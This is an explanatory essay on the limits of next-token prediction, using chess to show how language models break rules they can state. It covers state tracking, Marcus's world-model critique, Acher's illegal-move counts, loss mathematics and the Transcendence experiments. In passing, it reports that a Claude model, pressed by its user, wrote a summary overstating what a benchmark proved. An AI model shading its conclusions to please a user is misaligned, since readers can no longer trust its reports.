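# Limits of next-token prediction: known rules broken in play, lost positions and brittle competence

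## Next-token prediction, and how a chess game looks to a language model

A large language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to each piece of text, or token, that might come next. Developers train these programs mainly by next-token prediction: they run existing text through the program and repeatedly adjust it to give more probability to what actually followed. Programs trained this way can explain the rules of chess, but many have broken those rules in play, most often deep in a game or in an unusual position. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think prediction produces fluent imitation of text with no model of the world behind it. Others blame flaws in the training method, or an architecture that cannot keep track of a long series of changes. Still others think the errors occur because training is unfinished, and that later training corrects them. How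 far prediction can lead toward general intelligence depends in part on which explanation is right.

Chess is a convenient test because its rules are fixed and a short program can check every move. A conventional chess engine stores the board, so it plays only legal moves. A language model receives only text, and Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) point out in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* that experimenters therefore have to test whether it can keep track of the pieces. In their survey of 84 chess studies from 2023 to 2026, 18 of the 28 that involved language models measured legality or consistency with the position, compared with one of the 38 that involved human players.

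### Tokens and the loss

A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, roughly a short word or part of a word. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and the worked example in the tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses 32,000. Given some text, a model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to one.

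The training loop is short enough to describe in a sentence or two. For every position in every training text, take the tokens before that position, look up the token that really came next, and make that token a little more likely after those predecessors. McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, writes it out as a few lines of code and remarks that the "make more likely" step does most of the work. Inside that step sits the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted:

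loss = −ln (probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The training procedure calculates which direction to change each of the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to reduce the loss, then changes them all slightly.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". With invented figures, a model might give "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I", "like" 0.20 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.02 after "I really like". The three losses are then 3.00, 1.61 and 3.91, which average 2.84. The model's probability for the whole continuation is the product of the three probabilities, 0.0002, and the negative logarithm of that product equals the sum of the three losses. So a lower average loss means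 a higher probability for the training text as a whole.

Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the average loss. Here it is about 17, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 17 equally likely tokens. The same measure works for chess. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues trained small language models from scratch only on recorded games. The perplexity per move on unseen games was 23.6 after training on 15,000 games, 11.6 after 50,000 and 7.7 after 200,000.

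The loss has no term for truth or legality. In a collection of chess games, an illegal move and a good move that the player didn't choose count the same, because neither is the token that came next. Training lowers the probability of illegal moves only because any probability assigned to them leaves less for the moves people played.

### How a trained model writes

To produce text, a program uses the model to compute a probability for each possible next token, picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats. It stops at a length limit or when the model produces a token that marks the end. The program can always pick the most probable token, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities, which is sampling in the strict sense. Random drawing will occasionally pick a token with a probability of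 one in a hundred.

The model's output becomes part of its input, and in the basic loop nothing removes a token once it is there, which matters in a long game. The earlier tokens all came from real text during training, but a growing share of them come from the model during generation.

### Base models, later training and chains of thought

A model trained only by next-token prediction is a base model, and developers call this first stage pre-training. Public chatbots and agents are trained further, including to act like helpful assistants. The later stage most relevant to chess is reinforcement learning on outcomes. The model writes attempts at a task, an automatic check scores them (the proof holds, the program runs, the game ends in a win), and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely.

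The two stages look mechanically similar, since both raise the probability of some tokens after others, but the tokens come from different sources. McGoldrick compares two chess systems. One learns from a database of grandmaster games to predict the move a grandmaster would play, while the other, an idealised system, has explored every possible game and picks the move most likely to win. Both output one move at a time, but McGoldrick finds it strange to call the second a next-move predictor. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, however, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many techniques applied on top of a predictor mostly draw on intelligence that came from training the predictor. Raschka credits pre-training with supplying knowledge and later training with giving the model access to it.

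Published loss figures describe only the base model, because pre-training loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A chess result about "language models" may come from a base model, a chat assistant or a system with heavy outcome training, and therefore may not apply to the other two.

Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is text the model generates before its answer and can then use as input. When asked for a chess move, such a model may first list where the pieces are, try a candidate move, find a problem with it and try another. Without a chain of thought, the model has to work out the move entirely within the computation that produces the move's tokens.

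### One opening, written twice

Here is a short opening as a move list, a chess game written as its moves:

```
1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 d6 4. d4
```

The columns of the board are lettered a to h from left to right as White sees them, and the rows are numbered 1 to 8 from White's side. N stands for a knight and B for a bishop, and a move with no capital letter is a pawn move. In each numbered pair, White's move comes first. White has just moved a pawn to d4, and it is Black's turn.

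The same position in FEN, a one-line text code that gives a chess position directly, looks like this:

```
r1bqkbnr/ppp2ppp/2np4/1B2p3/3PP3/5N2/PPP2PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq d3 0 4
```

The first block describes the board row by row from the top, with capitals for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares. The other fields give the side to move (b, for Black), the remaining castling rights, the square a pawn has just skipped (which matters for en passant captures), the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the number of the current move.

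In the FEN line, the second row from the top is `ppp2ppp`, which means three pawns, two empty squares and three pawns, so the fourth square, d7, is empty. The move list never mentions d7. A reader has to recall that a black pawn starts there, see "d6" at Black's third move, and infer that this pawn made the move, since no other could. Working out the current position from a sequence of changes is called state tracking, where the state is the set of facts that determine what can happen next. A reader has to do this with the move list but not with FEN. A separate body of theory covers how well the usual architecture handles long sequences of changes.

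FEN still takes some decoding, because it uses digits to count empty squares. It also records facts that a picture of the board would not show. For example, a king's right to castle depends on whether it or the rook has already moved, so FEN has a separate field for that right.

Some researchers write moves in a third style that names the square a piece leaves and the square it lands on, so the opening above begins `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3`. Toshniwal and colleagues used this style with a vocabulary of 77 tokens: one for each of the 64 squares, plus a few for piece types and for the start and end of a game. They gave their models no board or rulebook. Yet to continue a game legally, a model has to produce output that reflects whose turn it is, where all the pieces stand, and which of them can move where.

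### A knight that may not move

In the position above, Black has an inviting capture, written Nxd4, in which the knight on c6 takes the pawn on d4. Under the Laws of Chess set by FIDE, the international chess federation, a move is legal only if it meets every relevant requirement in a series of articles, so the capture has to pass several tests.

The black knight on c6 came from b8 on the second move. Going from c6 to d4 takes it one column across and two rows down, which is how a knight moves, and d4 holds a white pawn that Black may capture. A player who checked only the knight and its target square would see nothing wrong and make the move.

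The last requirement is that a move may not expose the mover's own king to attack. If the knight leaves c6, nothing blocks the diagonal between White's bishop on b5 and Black's king on e8, because d7 has been empty since the pawn moved to d6. The bishop would then attack the king, so Nxd4 is illegal. Chess players call this a pin, and it also rules out the four other squares the knight could otherwise reach. In the two-square notation, a model that outputs "c6" as the starting square has already made a mistake, because no second token can complete a legal move.

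Small changes elsewhere on the board would make Nxd4 legal. If Black had played the rook's pawn to a6 on move three instead of moving the d-pawn, the d-pawn would still block the diagonal. If White had put the bishop on c4, the knight would not be pinned. The text "Nxd4" and the knight's starting and destination squares are the same in all these cases. The move's legality depends on four facts: the bishop is on b5, the knight is on c6, d7 is empty, and the king is on e8. The pin was completed by a quiet pawn move that didn't touch the bishop, the knight or the king.

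A bad move can still be legal. Black could, for example, play the queen to h4, where White's knight on f3 would take it.

### Stating, tracking and applying

People who say that a model "knows the rules" may mean any of three abilities. The first is stating a rule, for instance by answering whether a player may expose their own king. The second is tracking the current position accurately, for instance by reporting that d7 is empty after the seven half-moves above. The third is applying the rule to that position by rejecting Nxd4.

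A model can have one of these abilities without the others. A model whose whole vocabulary is 77 chess symbols cannot state any rule, however legally it plays. Another could give a textbook definition of a pin, lose track of the pawn's move to d6, and play Nxd4 because the move is legal on its mistaken version of the board. A third could report every piece correctly and still make the capture. The game record would show the same illegal move in both cases, so counting illegal moves cannot identify which ability failed. Supplying the position as FEN helps because the model no longer has to track the board.

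Much of the dispute is about whether language models have a world model, meaning an internal representation of a situation that the system keeps, updates and uses to choose what to say or do. In chess, this would be a pattern in the model's internal activity that encodes that d7 is empty, changes when a piece lands there, and influences the next move. A pattern that correlated with the board but had no effect on play would not count as a world model.

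How well a model plays may also depend on how familiar the position is. A position is out of distribution when it is unlike the examples a model was trained on. The opening above is old and common, and the training data may have included thousands of games that use it. Ciancarini and Pareschi note that public text is full of opening theory, annotated games and tactical exercises, so good play in standard chess may reflect exposure more than transferable skill. This is why researchers are interested in variants such as Chess960, which shuffles the starting order of the pieces on the back row.

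Test results also depend on the harness, the program that controls a model's input, allowed actions and memory. A harness may send the move list, the FEN line or both. It may also supply all the legal moves for the model to choose from, which nearly eliminates illegal moves from the results regardless of how well the model understands the position. The harness also sets the penalty for an error. One harness may allow several retries where another ends the game at once, so the same model can get quite different results under the two. For comparison, under FIDE's competitive rules, a human player's first illegal move gives the opponent two extra minutes, and a second normally loses the game.

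Playing strength is usually given as an Elo rating, which is estimated from game results. Under the standard formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent of the available points, counting a draw as half a point, and a player rated 400 points above should score about 91 percent. Only rating differences within the same pool of players are meaningful, so a language model rated 1500 from games against other models is not necessarily as strong as a person rated 1500 in tournaments.

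## The case that language models mimic without a model of the world

The most sceptical explanation for illegal moves is that a language model has no board in any sense and merely produces text that resembles chess. Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), makes this case at length. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of language models, and he treats chess as a small, checkable instance of a weakness that he finds in everything they do. His argument has five steps:

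1. The rules of chess are stable and widely published. A large model's training data almost certainly includes them, along with what are probably millions of games.
2. The model can state the rules. Marcus asked ChatGPT whether a queen can jump a knight, and it correctly answered that she can't and has to stop or go another way.
3. In an actual game, ChatGPT moved a queen over a knight. A reader, Jonty Westphal, sent Marcus the example.
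4. The best explanation is that the model never formed a lasting representation of the board that it could update after each move. It was recombining pieces of text about chess.
5. The same lack explains errors far from chess, because there too the model has text about things and no stable record of the things themselves.

The first two steps rule out ignorance of the rules, and they suggest that chess should be an easy case. If a model can't build a reliable picture of a chessboard from so much evidence, Marcus sees little reason to expect it to build one of a business or a battlefield.

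### A board that a program can look up

Marcus says a world model represents particular things in some part of the world, and has to be "persistent, stable, updatable" and ideally up to date. It may be incomplete and sometimes wrong, but it has to be trustworthy. His examples include a database of people and their addresses, the maps and inventory in a video game, and an ant's running estimate of its location, which lets it walk straight home after wandering.

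Chess programs have had such a model from the start. Alan Turing designed one in the late 1940s, before he had a machine to run it on, that updated a record of the board after every move. Stockfish, the leading engine today, still keeps such a record. It uses a neural network to judge positions, but conventional code works out the available moves from the stored board. A programmer can point to the part of memory that holds the contents of the square d7, which nobody can do with a language model. Marcus argues that the developers of language models hoped such structures would emerge from statistics.

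On his account, a model that doesn't track the board can still play the opening by imitation. After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3, the reply Nc6 is one of the most common continuations in print, so a model can produce it from word statistics alone. White's first move can lead to only 20 positions, and few of those are common. By the middlegame there are billions of possible positions, and most have no continuation to copy, so the model plays worse and starts making illegal moves.

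In *LLMs aren't world models* (August 2025), a programmer describes the same pattern after playing weak moves on purpose so that the model could not rely on familiar openings. The model replied with decent moves and cheerful commentary until about move 10, when it tried to move a knight that wasn't there. A newer attempt went wrong by move 9. *LLM chess*, a Spectator column from the same month, also described sensible openings followed by serious errors, although most of the games it covered ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves.

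### Acher's tests

After receiving the queen example, Marcus asked Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist in France, to look at o3, an OpenAI model that writes a long chain of thought before answering. In one game o3, playing White, chose exd7+, a pawn capture that gives check. Black's queen pinned that pawn to White's king, so the move was illegal for the same reason as Nxd4 in the opening shown earlier. Acher also forced illegal moves from o3 after four moves and after six, and he saw no progress in chess among general reasoning models. He then reported in *GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess* that a four-move sequence also produced an illegal move from GPT-5, though he called this "a very specific example".

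These results show how easily a determined opponent could make the models fail. They can't be used to estimate how often the models fail, because Acher was looking for sequences that would cause failures. Move four is still in the opening, so the results fit Marcus's account of openings only if the unfamiliarity of a position matters more than how far the game has progressed.

Two years earlier, Acher had measured how often language models make illegal moves. For *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023), he ran hundreds of games between OpenAI models and chess engines. The best model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, was a text-completion model not tuned for chat, and it received only a game header and the moves so far. In 439 games against Stockfish, it produced 70 outputs that were not legal moves. These occurred in 16 percent of the games but made up only 0.3 percent of about 23,000 moves. Most of the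 70 were "1-0", the notation for a White win. Nearly all of those came when the model had Black and was usually losing, so they may have been resignations. Excluding the "1-0" outputs, stray comments and unfinished pawn promotions, 1.4 percent of the games contained a move that broke the rules.

Two of Acher's findings count against the idea that models play legally only while they can copy. The games averaged 50 moves and one lasted 174, yet he did not find that legality got worse as games went on. He also began some games with ten random moves, which produced positions that hardly anyone would have played or written about, and the model completed 71 of 73 such games without an illegal move. Copied continuations can't explain that result, so some information about where the pieces stood, in whatever form, must have influenced the output.

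GPT-4, which OpenAI had tuned for chat, did worse. It made an illegal move in 32 percent of its games against Stockfish, or on 0.66 percent of its moves. The first figure sounds like failure and the second like near mastery, but they describe the same play. If a model errs with probability p on each move, and the errors are independent, then over n moves

chance of at least one illegal move = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

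GPT-4's games averaged 48 moves. If each move independently has a 0.66 percent chance of being illegal, about 27 percent of games that long will contain at least one illegal move, which is close to what Acher counted. Critics tend to quote the rate per game, and defenders the rate per move.

### An absent board or a faulty one

Step 4 is an inference to the best explanation, so it depends on what else could explain the queen's jump. As with the pinned knight earlier, the model may have failed to track one piece, or it may have represented the position correctly but failed to apply the rule.

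The kinds of illegal move a model makes offer some evidence of whether it tracks the board. If it has no internal board, its illegal moves should often be far from legal, and they should become common as soon as a game leaves familiar positions. If its board is imperfect, most should be near misses that would be legal if one or two facts about the position were different. Acher examined eight illegal moves by gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Three moved a pinned piece, three jumped over a piece in the way, one used a pawn to capture a pawn of its own colour, and one sent a piece to a square it could not reach. The first six look like near misses, and Acher found the pins "a bit tricky". But eight moves is a tiny sample, and a skilful imitator with no internal board might also produce near misses, since moves that resemble those in real games are often almost legal.

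Balogh and Jelasity (2026) apply a stricter standard called soundness, which requires a model to generate only valid sequences, though not necessarily all of them. A single illegal move proves that a model is unsound. The test is sensible for anyone who needs a guarantee, but a model can fail it whether it has no internal representation of the board or has one that is right 99.9 percent of the time.

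Marcus's definition allows for world models that are sometimes wrong, so one illegal move cannot show that a system has no model. His examples support the weaker conclusion that whatever representation these systems have is too unreliable to trust. That may be enough to justify his warnings about relying on them, but not his claim that they "never induce" a proper model of the board.

### Whether a world model has to be explicit

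The definition does not mention data structures. A persistent, updatable representation could also be distributed, meaning spread over many of a network's internal numbers, with no single number standing for d7. Yet much of Marcus's case rests on the absence of explicit structures. He points out that nobody can find where a language model stores what it has learned about a person, or the procedure that updates it. This shows that the model is hard to inspect, but the information could still be there. Stockfish shows that an explicit board is enough for legal play, not that one is necessary.

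Marcus anticipates some of this. He calls one study of the game Othello the only solid evidence he has seen that a network maintains and uses a full model of even modest complexity. (Experiments that look for boards inside networks are discussed later.) In a note, he also considers Google DeepMind's rival definition of a world model as a function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. He doubts that such functions will be enough for general intelligence and prefers something closer to a physics engine, which represents particular entities and their properties. But he concedes that perhaps any sort of model would count if "state" is read broadly enough.

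If a distributed representation counts as a world model, Marcus needs evidence about what goes on inside the networks, and illegal moves alone don't provide it. If only an explicit structure counts, language models lack a world model almost by definition, but little follows about how well they will play.

In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, an earlier reply to Marcus, Scott Alexander questioned whether people have explicit world models. He thinks humans have world models only in the sense that messy patterns of thought approximate one when they work well. Marcus has an answer in the work of the psychologist Randy Gallistel, who argues that even ants store variables, in the computer science sense, for things like their current location. If Gallistel is right, explicit variables were useful enough to evolve, but that doesn't settle whether training can produce something equivalent in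 a network.

### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker actually produces, including slips. The same distinction suggests that a model might be able to track a chess game and still fail because of how someone prompted or ran it.

*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* argued in 2023, when videos of ChatGPT's illegal moves were popular, that the same system could play chess with the right prompt. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, summarised later experiments by the blogger Dynomight, in which GPT-4o played much better after it received a few examples and repeated the whole move list before choosing a move. Neither change gave the model the positions of the pieces in the current game, so the improvement must have drawn on abilities it already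 had.

The method of choosing tokens also matters. Acher ran some games at a higher temperature, which makes the program more likely to choose less probable tokens. His counts imply that about 29 percent of those games contained an illegal output, compared with about 12 percent when the program always took the most probable token. The games were not matched in other respects, and many of the illegal outputs were resignations or formatting errors. But both sets of games used the same trained model, so the gap can't be due to a difference in what the model had learned.

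Some forms of help are less useful to the defence because they do part of the model's task for it. *Playing chess with GPT* proposes giving the model the current position at every turn, because no one should expect it to keep the board "in its head". That may well produce legal moves, but relying on it concedes Marcus's point about tracking, since an outside program now keeps track of the board. IBM's *An Atari game from 1979 “wrecked” ChatGPT in chess* responds to a match that Marcus also cites, and raises the similar possibility of using a notepad and code.

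*Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026), a post on a York University site, cites a benchmark in which giving a Claude model a list of the legal moves raised its rate of legal moves from 8 to 73 percent. The post's summary, which Claude wrote after its user pressed the point, treats this as proof that the model can't derive legal moves from the board. But the model still failed 27 percent of the time when it only had to pick from a list, and the lack of an internal model of the board can't explain those failures.

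If defenders of the competence reply attribute every failure to bad conditions, no result could show that an ability is missing. Marcus also cares more about reliability than hidden ability, so an ability that appears only under the right prompt would matter little by his standard. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he writes that he has no interest in an artificial general intelligence that can't do arithmetic and would not entrust global infrastructure to one.

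### Playing from a move list

Marcus remarks that no experienced human player would try to jump a queen over a knight. Experienced players, however, normally have a board in front of them. A language model that receives only a move list is playing something more like blindfold chess, in which a player hears the moves and has to remember where the pieces are. Strong players can do this for a whole game. Many weaker players who rarely break a rule at the board would lose track and might well send a queen through a knight they had forgotten, but nobody would conclude from this that they had no concept of a board.

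The comparison is imperfect. A model can use the full move list at every turn, so it resembles someone who has the score sheet but no pieces. But a person can work through a score sheet slowly, while a model without a chain of thought has to produce its move at once. People also tend to notice when they have lost the position, whereas the model in the programmer's game kept producing cheerful comments until it moved the missing knight.

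Karthik Tadepalli played one game against each major model in 2025 for *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess*. Apart from one model that was checkmated early, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 finished without hallucinating. Claude printed the entire game history on each move. After o3 tried and failed to use a Python library to track the board, it spent a long time reconstructing the position at every turn. When Tadepalli mistyped his checkmating move, o3 told him it was illegal. Some models had done worse in earlier games when he asked them to play "blindfolded", and he suspects the word itself held them back.

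A single game proves little, but Acher could force this same model into an illegal move within four moves. It could evidently work out a position well enough to reject someone else's move, at least when it took the time. Rebuilding the board at each turn may not satisfy Marcus's requirement of persistence. It is like setting up the pieces again from the score sheet before every move, which is slow and error-prone but requires some grasp of how moves change a board.

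### From chess to other errors

Marcus supports step 5 with many kinds of failure. ChatGPT described the actor Harry Shearer as British, although Wikipedia correctly gives his birthplace as Los Angeles. In a game of tic-tac-toe that used y's and z's instead of X's and O's, Grok 3 lost to Marcus and kept playing after he had three in a row. In an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, a Claude model running a small shop announced that it would eliminate discount codes, then offered them again within days.

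These failures probably don't share a cause. Shearer's birthplace never changes, so the model had no state to lose and needed to recall a fact reliably. Tic-tac-toe is much closer to chess. The shop is in between, since Claude had to remember a decision and stick to it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has observed that "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI systems lack, according to *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026). Used that loosely, the term can describe any error but doesn't help predict which errors will occur.

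*LLMs aren't world models* predicted that language models would never manage large code bases autonomously. It argued that tracking the pieces would help a model predict chess text only marginally, if at all, so training would do little to teach it to track them, and that the same would apply to software. The prediction now looks wrong. Coding agents might still lack an internal world model and succeed because they reread files and run tests, so that the state of the program is stored outside the model. But in that case the lack of an internal world model is less of an obstacle than the essay supposed.

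The general view still has prominent supporters. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to build world models at his startup AMI, calls large language models a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). Louis Castricato, a computer scientist then in his eighth year of studying them, felt similarly (AP, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, 2026). But supporters don't all want the same replacement. LeCun wants systems that learn by observing the world and can predict the consequences of their own actions, which sounds more like the DeepMind definition than Marcus's physics engine. Marcus has written that he isn't clear how LeCun defines "world model".

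In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) emphasize reliability and argue for systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. They think this combination is probably necessary for progress, because reliable answers about objects in the world require world models, which symbolic methods can provide, but they don't think it is sufficient. They also note that neural networks output probabilities and may therefore predict outcomes that violate a constraint. In chess, even a network with an excellent internal representation of the board would have this problem. As long as it gives illegal moves some small probability, a program that samples from its output will eventually play one unless something outside the network checks each move first.

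## The case that good prediction requires a model of the world

Supporters of next-token prediction accept that a program can predict the easy parts of a text by copying surface patterns, but they argue that to predict the rest it has to work out what produced the text. For a chess game, that means the position and the players. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, made this argument in March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. In Thompson's transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he tells Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, that text is "a projection of the world".

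Sutskever's example is a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page the detective gathers everyone to name the criminal, and the text stops just before the name. Almost any language model could predict that a name comes next, but it would have to follow the clues to predict the right one. Sutskever argued that a model's understanding of the text increases as it gets better at predicting words like this one.

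He traced the idea to OpenAI's early interest in compression. A good predictor can store a text in less space by giving likely tokens shorter codes, and Pachocki still treats training a predictor and training a compressor as equivalent. Sutskever believed that a program could compress text very well only by finding the hidden structure in it. OpenAI found early support when it trained a small network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and one unit came to track whether a review was positive or negative. Sutskever's other example was that models trained only on text can report that red is closer to orange than to blue.

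Both examples show that prediction can teach a model things no one set out to teach it. But both involve features that affect a lot of text. A reviewer's opinion influences words throughout the review, whereas a pinned knight may affect only one move in a game.

### Predicting a writer and being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more ability than producing it, so training on human text doesn't limit a model to the ability of the people who wrote it. His example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a program that reads "8633" and has to predict "89" and "97" must find the factors. With large primes, no known method can do this in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, and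 Yudkowsky didn't expect GPT models to manage it either.

Ordinary writing has the same property to a lesser degree. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, so predicting it perfectly would require knowing the findings in advance. People also spend hours revising a paragraph that the model has to predict in one pass, with a fixed amount of computation for each token. In chess, a grandmaster may think for twenty minutes before a move, but the game record contains only the move.

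Yudkowsky also applies this to mistakes. An actress who knows someone well enough to predict their errors can reproduce those errors on stage without being prone to them herself. Similarly, a model that continues a beginner's game with a blunder may be predicting the beginner accurately, so the blunder doesn't show how well the model could play. This doesn't explain illegal moves. Databases of completed games contain almost none, so a model that plays one has made a prediction error.

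A model that produces one token at a time may still need to consider what comes later. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that looking ahead helps a model predict the next move in a chess game, because players choose moves for their consequences. Training also adjusts the computation at earlier tokens so that it is useful for predicting later ones. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander compares this training with how the brain learns. According to the neuroscientific theory of predictive coding, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input, and it develops a world model in doing so. If the theory is right, the fact that a system learned by predicting what comes next places no obvious limit on what it learned.

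Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". Commenters on his post objected that this compares predicting the internet almost perfectly with merely functioning as a typical person. One noted that practically every task, chess included, leaves room for improvement beyond human ability. Another complained that the post's title is about what GPT models are, while its argument concerns only the task they train on. Defenders replied that Yudkowsky needed to claim only that the loss keeps rewarding better prediction after a model reaches human level. That claim seems correct and answers the natural objection, but it leaves open how far any particular model will get.

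### What the lowest possible loss requires

For chess, the supporters' argument can be made exact. Suppose that in some position players choose move A 70 percent of the time and move B 30 percent of the time. A predictor that gives the moves exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.61. If it gives each move 50 percent, its average loss is 0.69, and if it gives A 90 percent and B 10 percent, the loss is 0.76. No other choice of probabilities does as well as 70 and 30. In general, if p is the true probability of each move and q is the model's,

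average loss = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln (p / q)

The first sum is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the players are, and no model can reduce it. The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from wrong probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p for every move. If the training games are all legal, illegal moves have a true probability of zero, so the ideal predictor also gives them zero probability and never plays them.

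In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this result. It covers any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for how each token changes the state. A model recovers such a world if, after every valid sequence, it can produce exactly the continuations the rules allow. They proved that a model meets this standard if and only if it always gives some probability to every valid next token and none to any invalid one, so predicting single tokens exactly is enough to get whole sequences right.

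In the opening used earlier, 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 d6 4. d4, Black's knight may not take on d4 because it is pinned to the king. The moves 1. d4 d6 2. e4 e5 3. Nf3 Nc6 4. Bb5 lead to the same position, although the bishop's move now completes the pin instead of the pawn's move to d6. The legal replies are the same, so an ideal predictor has to rule out Nxd4 after both move lists. It also has to rule out the same moves after any other two games that reach the same position.

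The proof concerns what a model outputs and doesn't require an internal board. An impossibly large table listing every possible game and the probabilities of each next move would also satisfy it. Real models can't work that way. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used about a billion games from the website Lichess and found that most positions between about move 16 and the endgame occurred only once. Like Acher's games with random openings, this rules out copying as the explanation for good middlegame predictions, but it doesn't show that the network represents the board internally.

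### Outplaying the players in the data

The same mathematics seems to limit a model's playing strength, because a model that matches its data perfectly will also match the players' mistakes. Zhang and colleagues proved this for an idealised case in which every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position. A model that samples its moves from the resulting mixture cannot on average do better than the best player in the data. To surpass the players, it has to favour the most probable moves more strongly than the data do, which in practice means lowering the temperature.

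An invented example shows why that helps. Suppose that in a difficult position each player finds the best move 40 percent of the time and otherwise makes one of six blunders, each with a probability of 10 percent. A model that draws from these probabilities plays the best move 40 percent of the time, like the players. A model that always takes the most probable move plays the best move every time, because the players' errors are split among six moves. If all the errors were the same blunder, that blunder would have a probability of 60 percent and the model would always play it.

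Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training small, 50-million-parameter language models on the text of Lichess games. They gave the models no board and no rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300, and a third from those up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, which the team had rated on Lichess's scale. At a temperature close to zero, the first two models played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. At the ordinary temperature of 1, they did not have this advantage.

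For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23 to 30 percent. The average gain in winning chances was only about two percentage points per move. Much of it came from large gains in a few positions, which fits the idea that a lower temperature acts like a majority vote among the players and removes occasional blunders.

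The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were not varied enough, and they did find less variety in that group's moves. They say a 1000-rated player may be like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player is not like a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. If few of the players would consider a good move, a vote among them can't supply it.

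Some of the same researchers studied this condition with invented facts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20 percent of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. Real people often share misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues also examined two other ways for a model to outdo its sources. It can benefit when people write mostly about what they know, and it may be able to combine facts that no single person knew together. Sutskever had gone further in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, suggesting that a good enough predictor could extrapolate from ordinary people to how a person with far greater ability would behave.

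The chess result doesn't go that far. Zhang and colleagues write that they showed only the removal of errors and have no evidence of new abstract reasoning. Still, the result refutes the simple claim that a predictor can never outperform the people it learned from. The models must also have played legally nearly all the time to reach a rating of 1500, because the program allowed five attempts at each move and counted the game as lost if none was legal. The retries can't have helped much, since a model near zero temperature will usually make the same attempt five times.

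### A rule that matters in one position in fifty

The argument weakens when the predictor is good but not ideal. Suppose that a model predicts chess moves perfectly except that it ignores pins. Suppose also that pins matter in 2 percent of positions, and that in those positions the model gives illegal moves a total probability of 10 percent. It divides the other 90 percent among the legal moves in the right proportions, so each legal move gets nine-tenths of the probability it should have. The costs, in the natural-logarithm units of loss called nats, are

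```
extra loss where a pin matters:    −ln 0.9       = 0.105
average extra loss per move:       0.02 × 0.105  = 0.002
share of moves that are illegal:   0.02 × 0.10   = 0.2 percent
```

The last line assumes that the program samples moves from the model's probabilities. An illegal-move rate of 0.2 percent is enough to spoil a fair number of long games, yet the model's average loss is almost the same as a perfect predictor's. The perplexities that Toshniwal and colleagues reported imply that their model's loss fell by about 0.41 nats per move when they increased the training data from 50,000 to 200,000 games, which is nearly 200 times the total loss added by ignoring pins.

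Training still penalises the gap, and with enough games and a large enough network the model should learn about pins. But the benefit shrinks as the model improves. Cutting the illegal probability in those positions from 10 percent to 1 percent lowers the loss by an average of 0.0019 nats per move. Cutting it from 1 percent to 0.1 percent lowers the loss by only 0.0002. The benefit is even smaller for a general language model, because chess is a tiny part of its training text. If one token in 10,000 belonged to a chess game, learning all about pins would lower the model's overall loss by roughly 0.0000002 nats.

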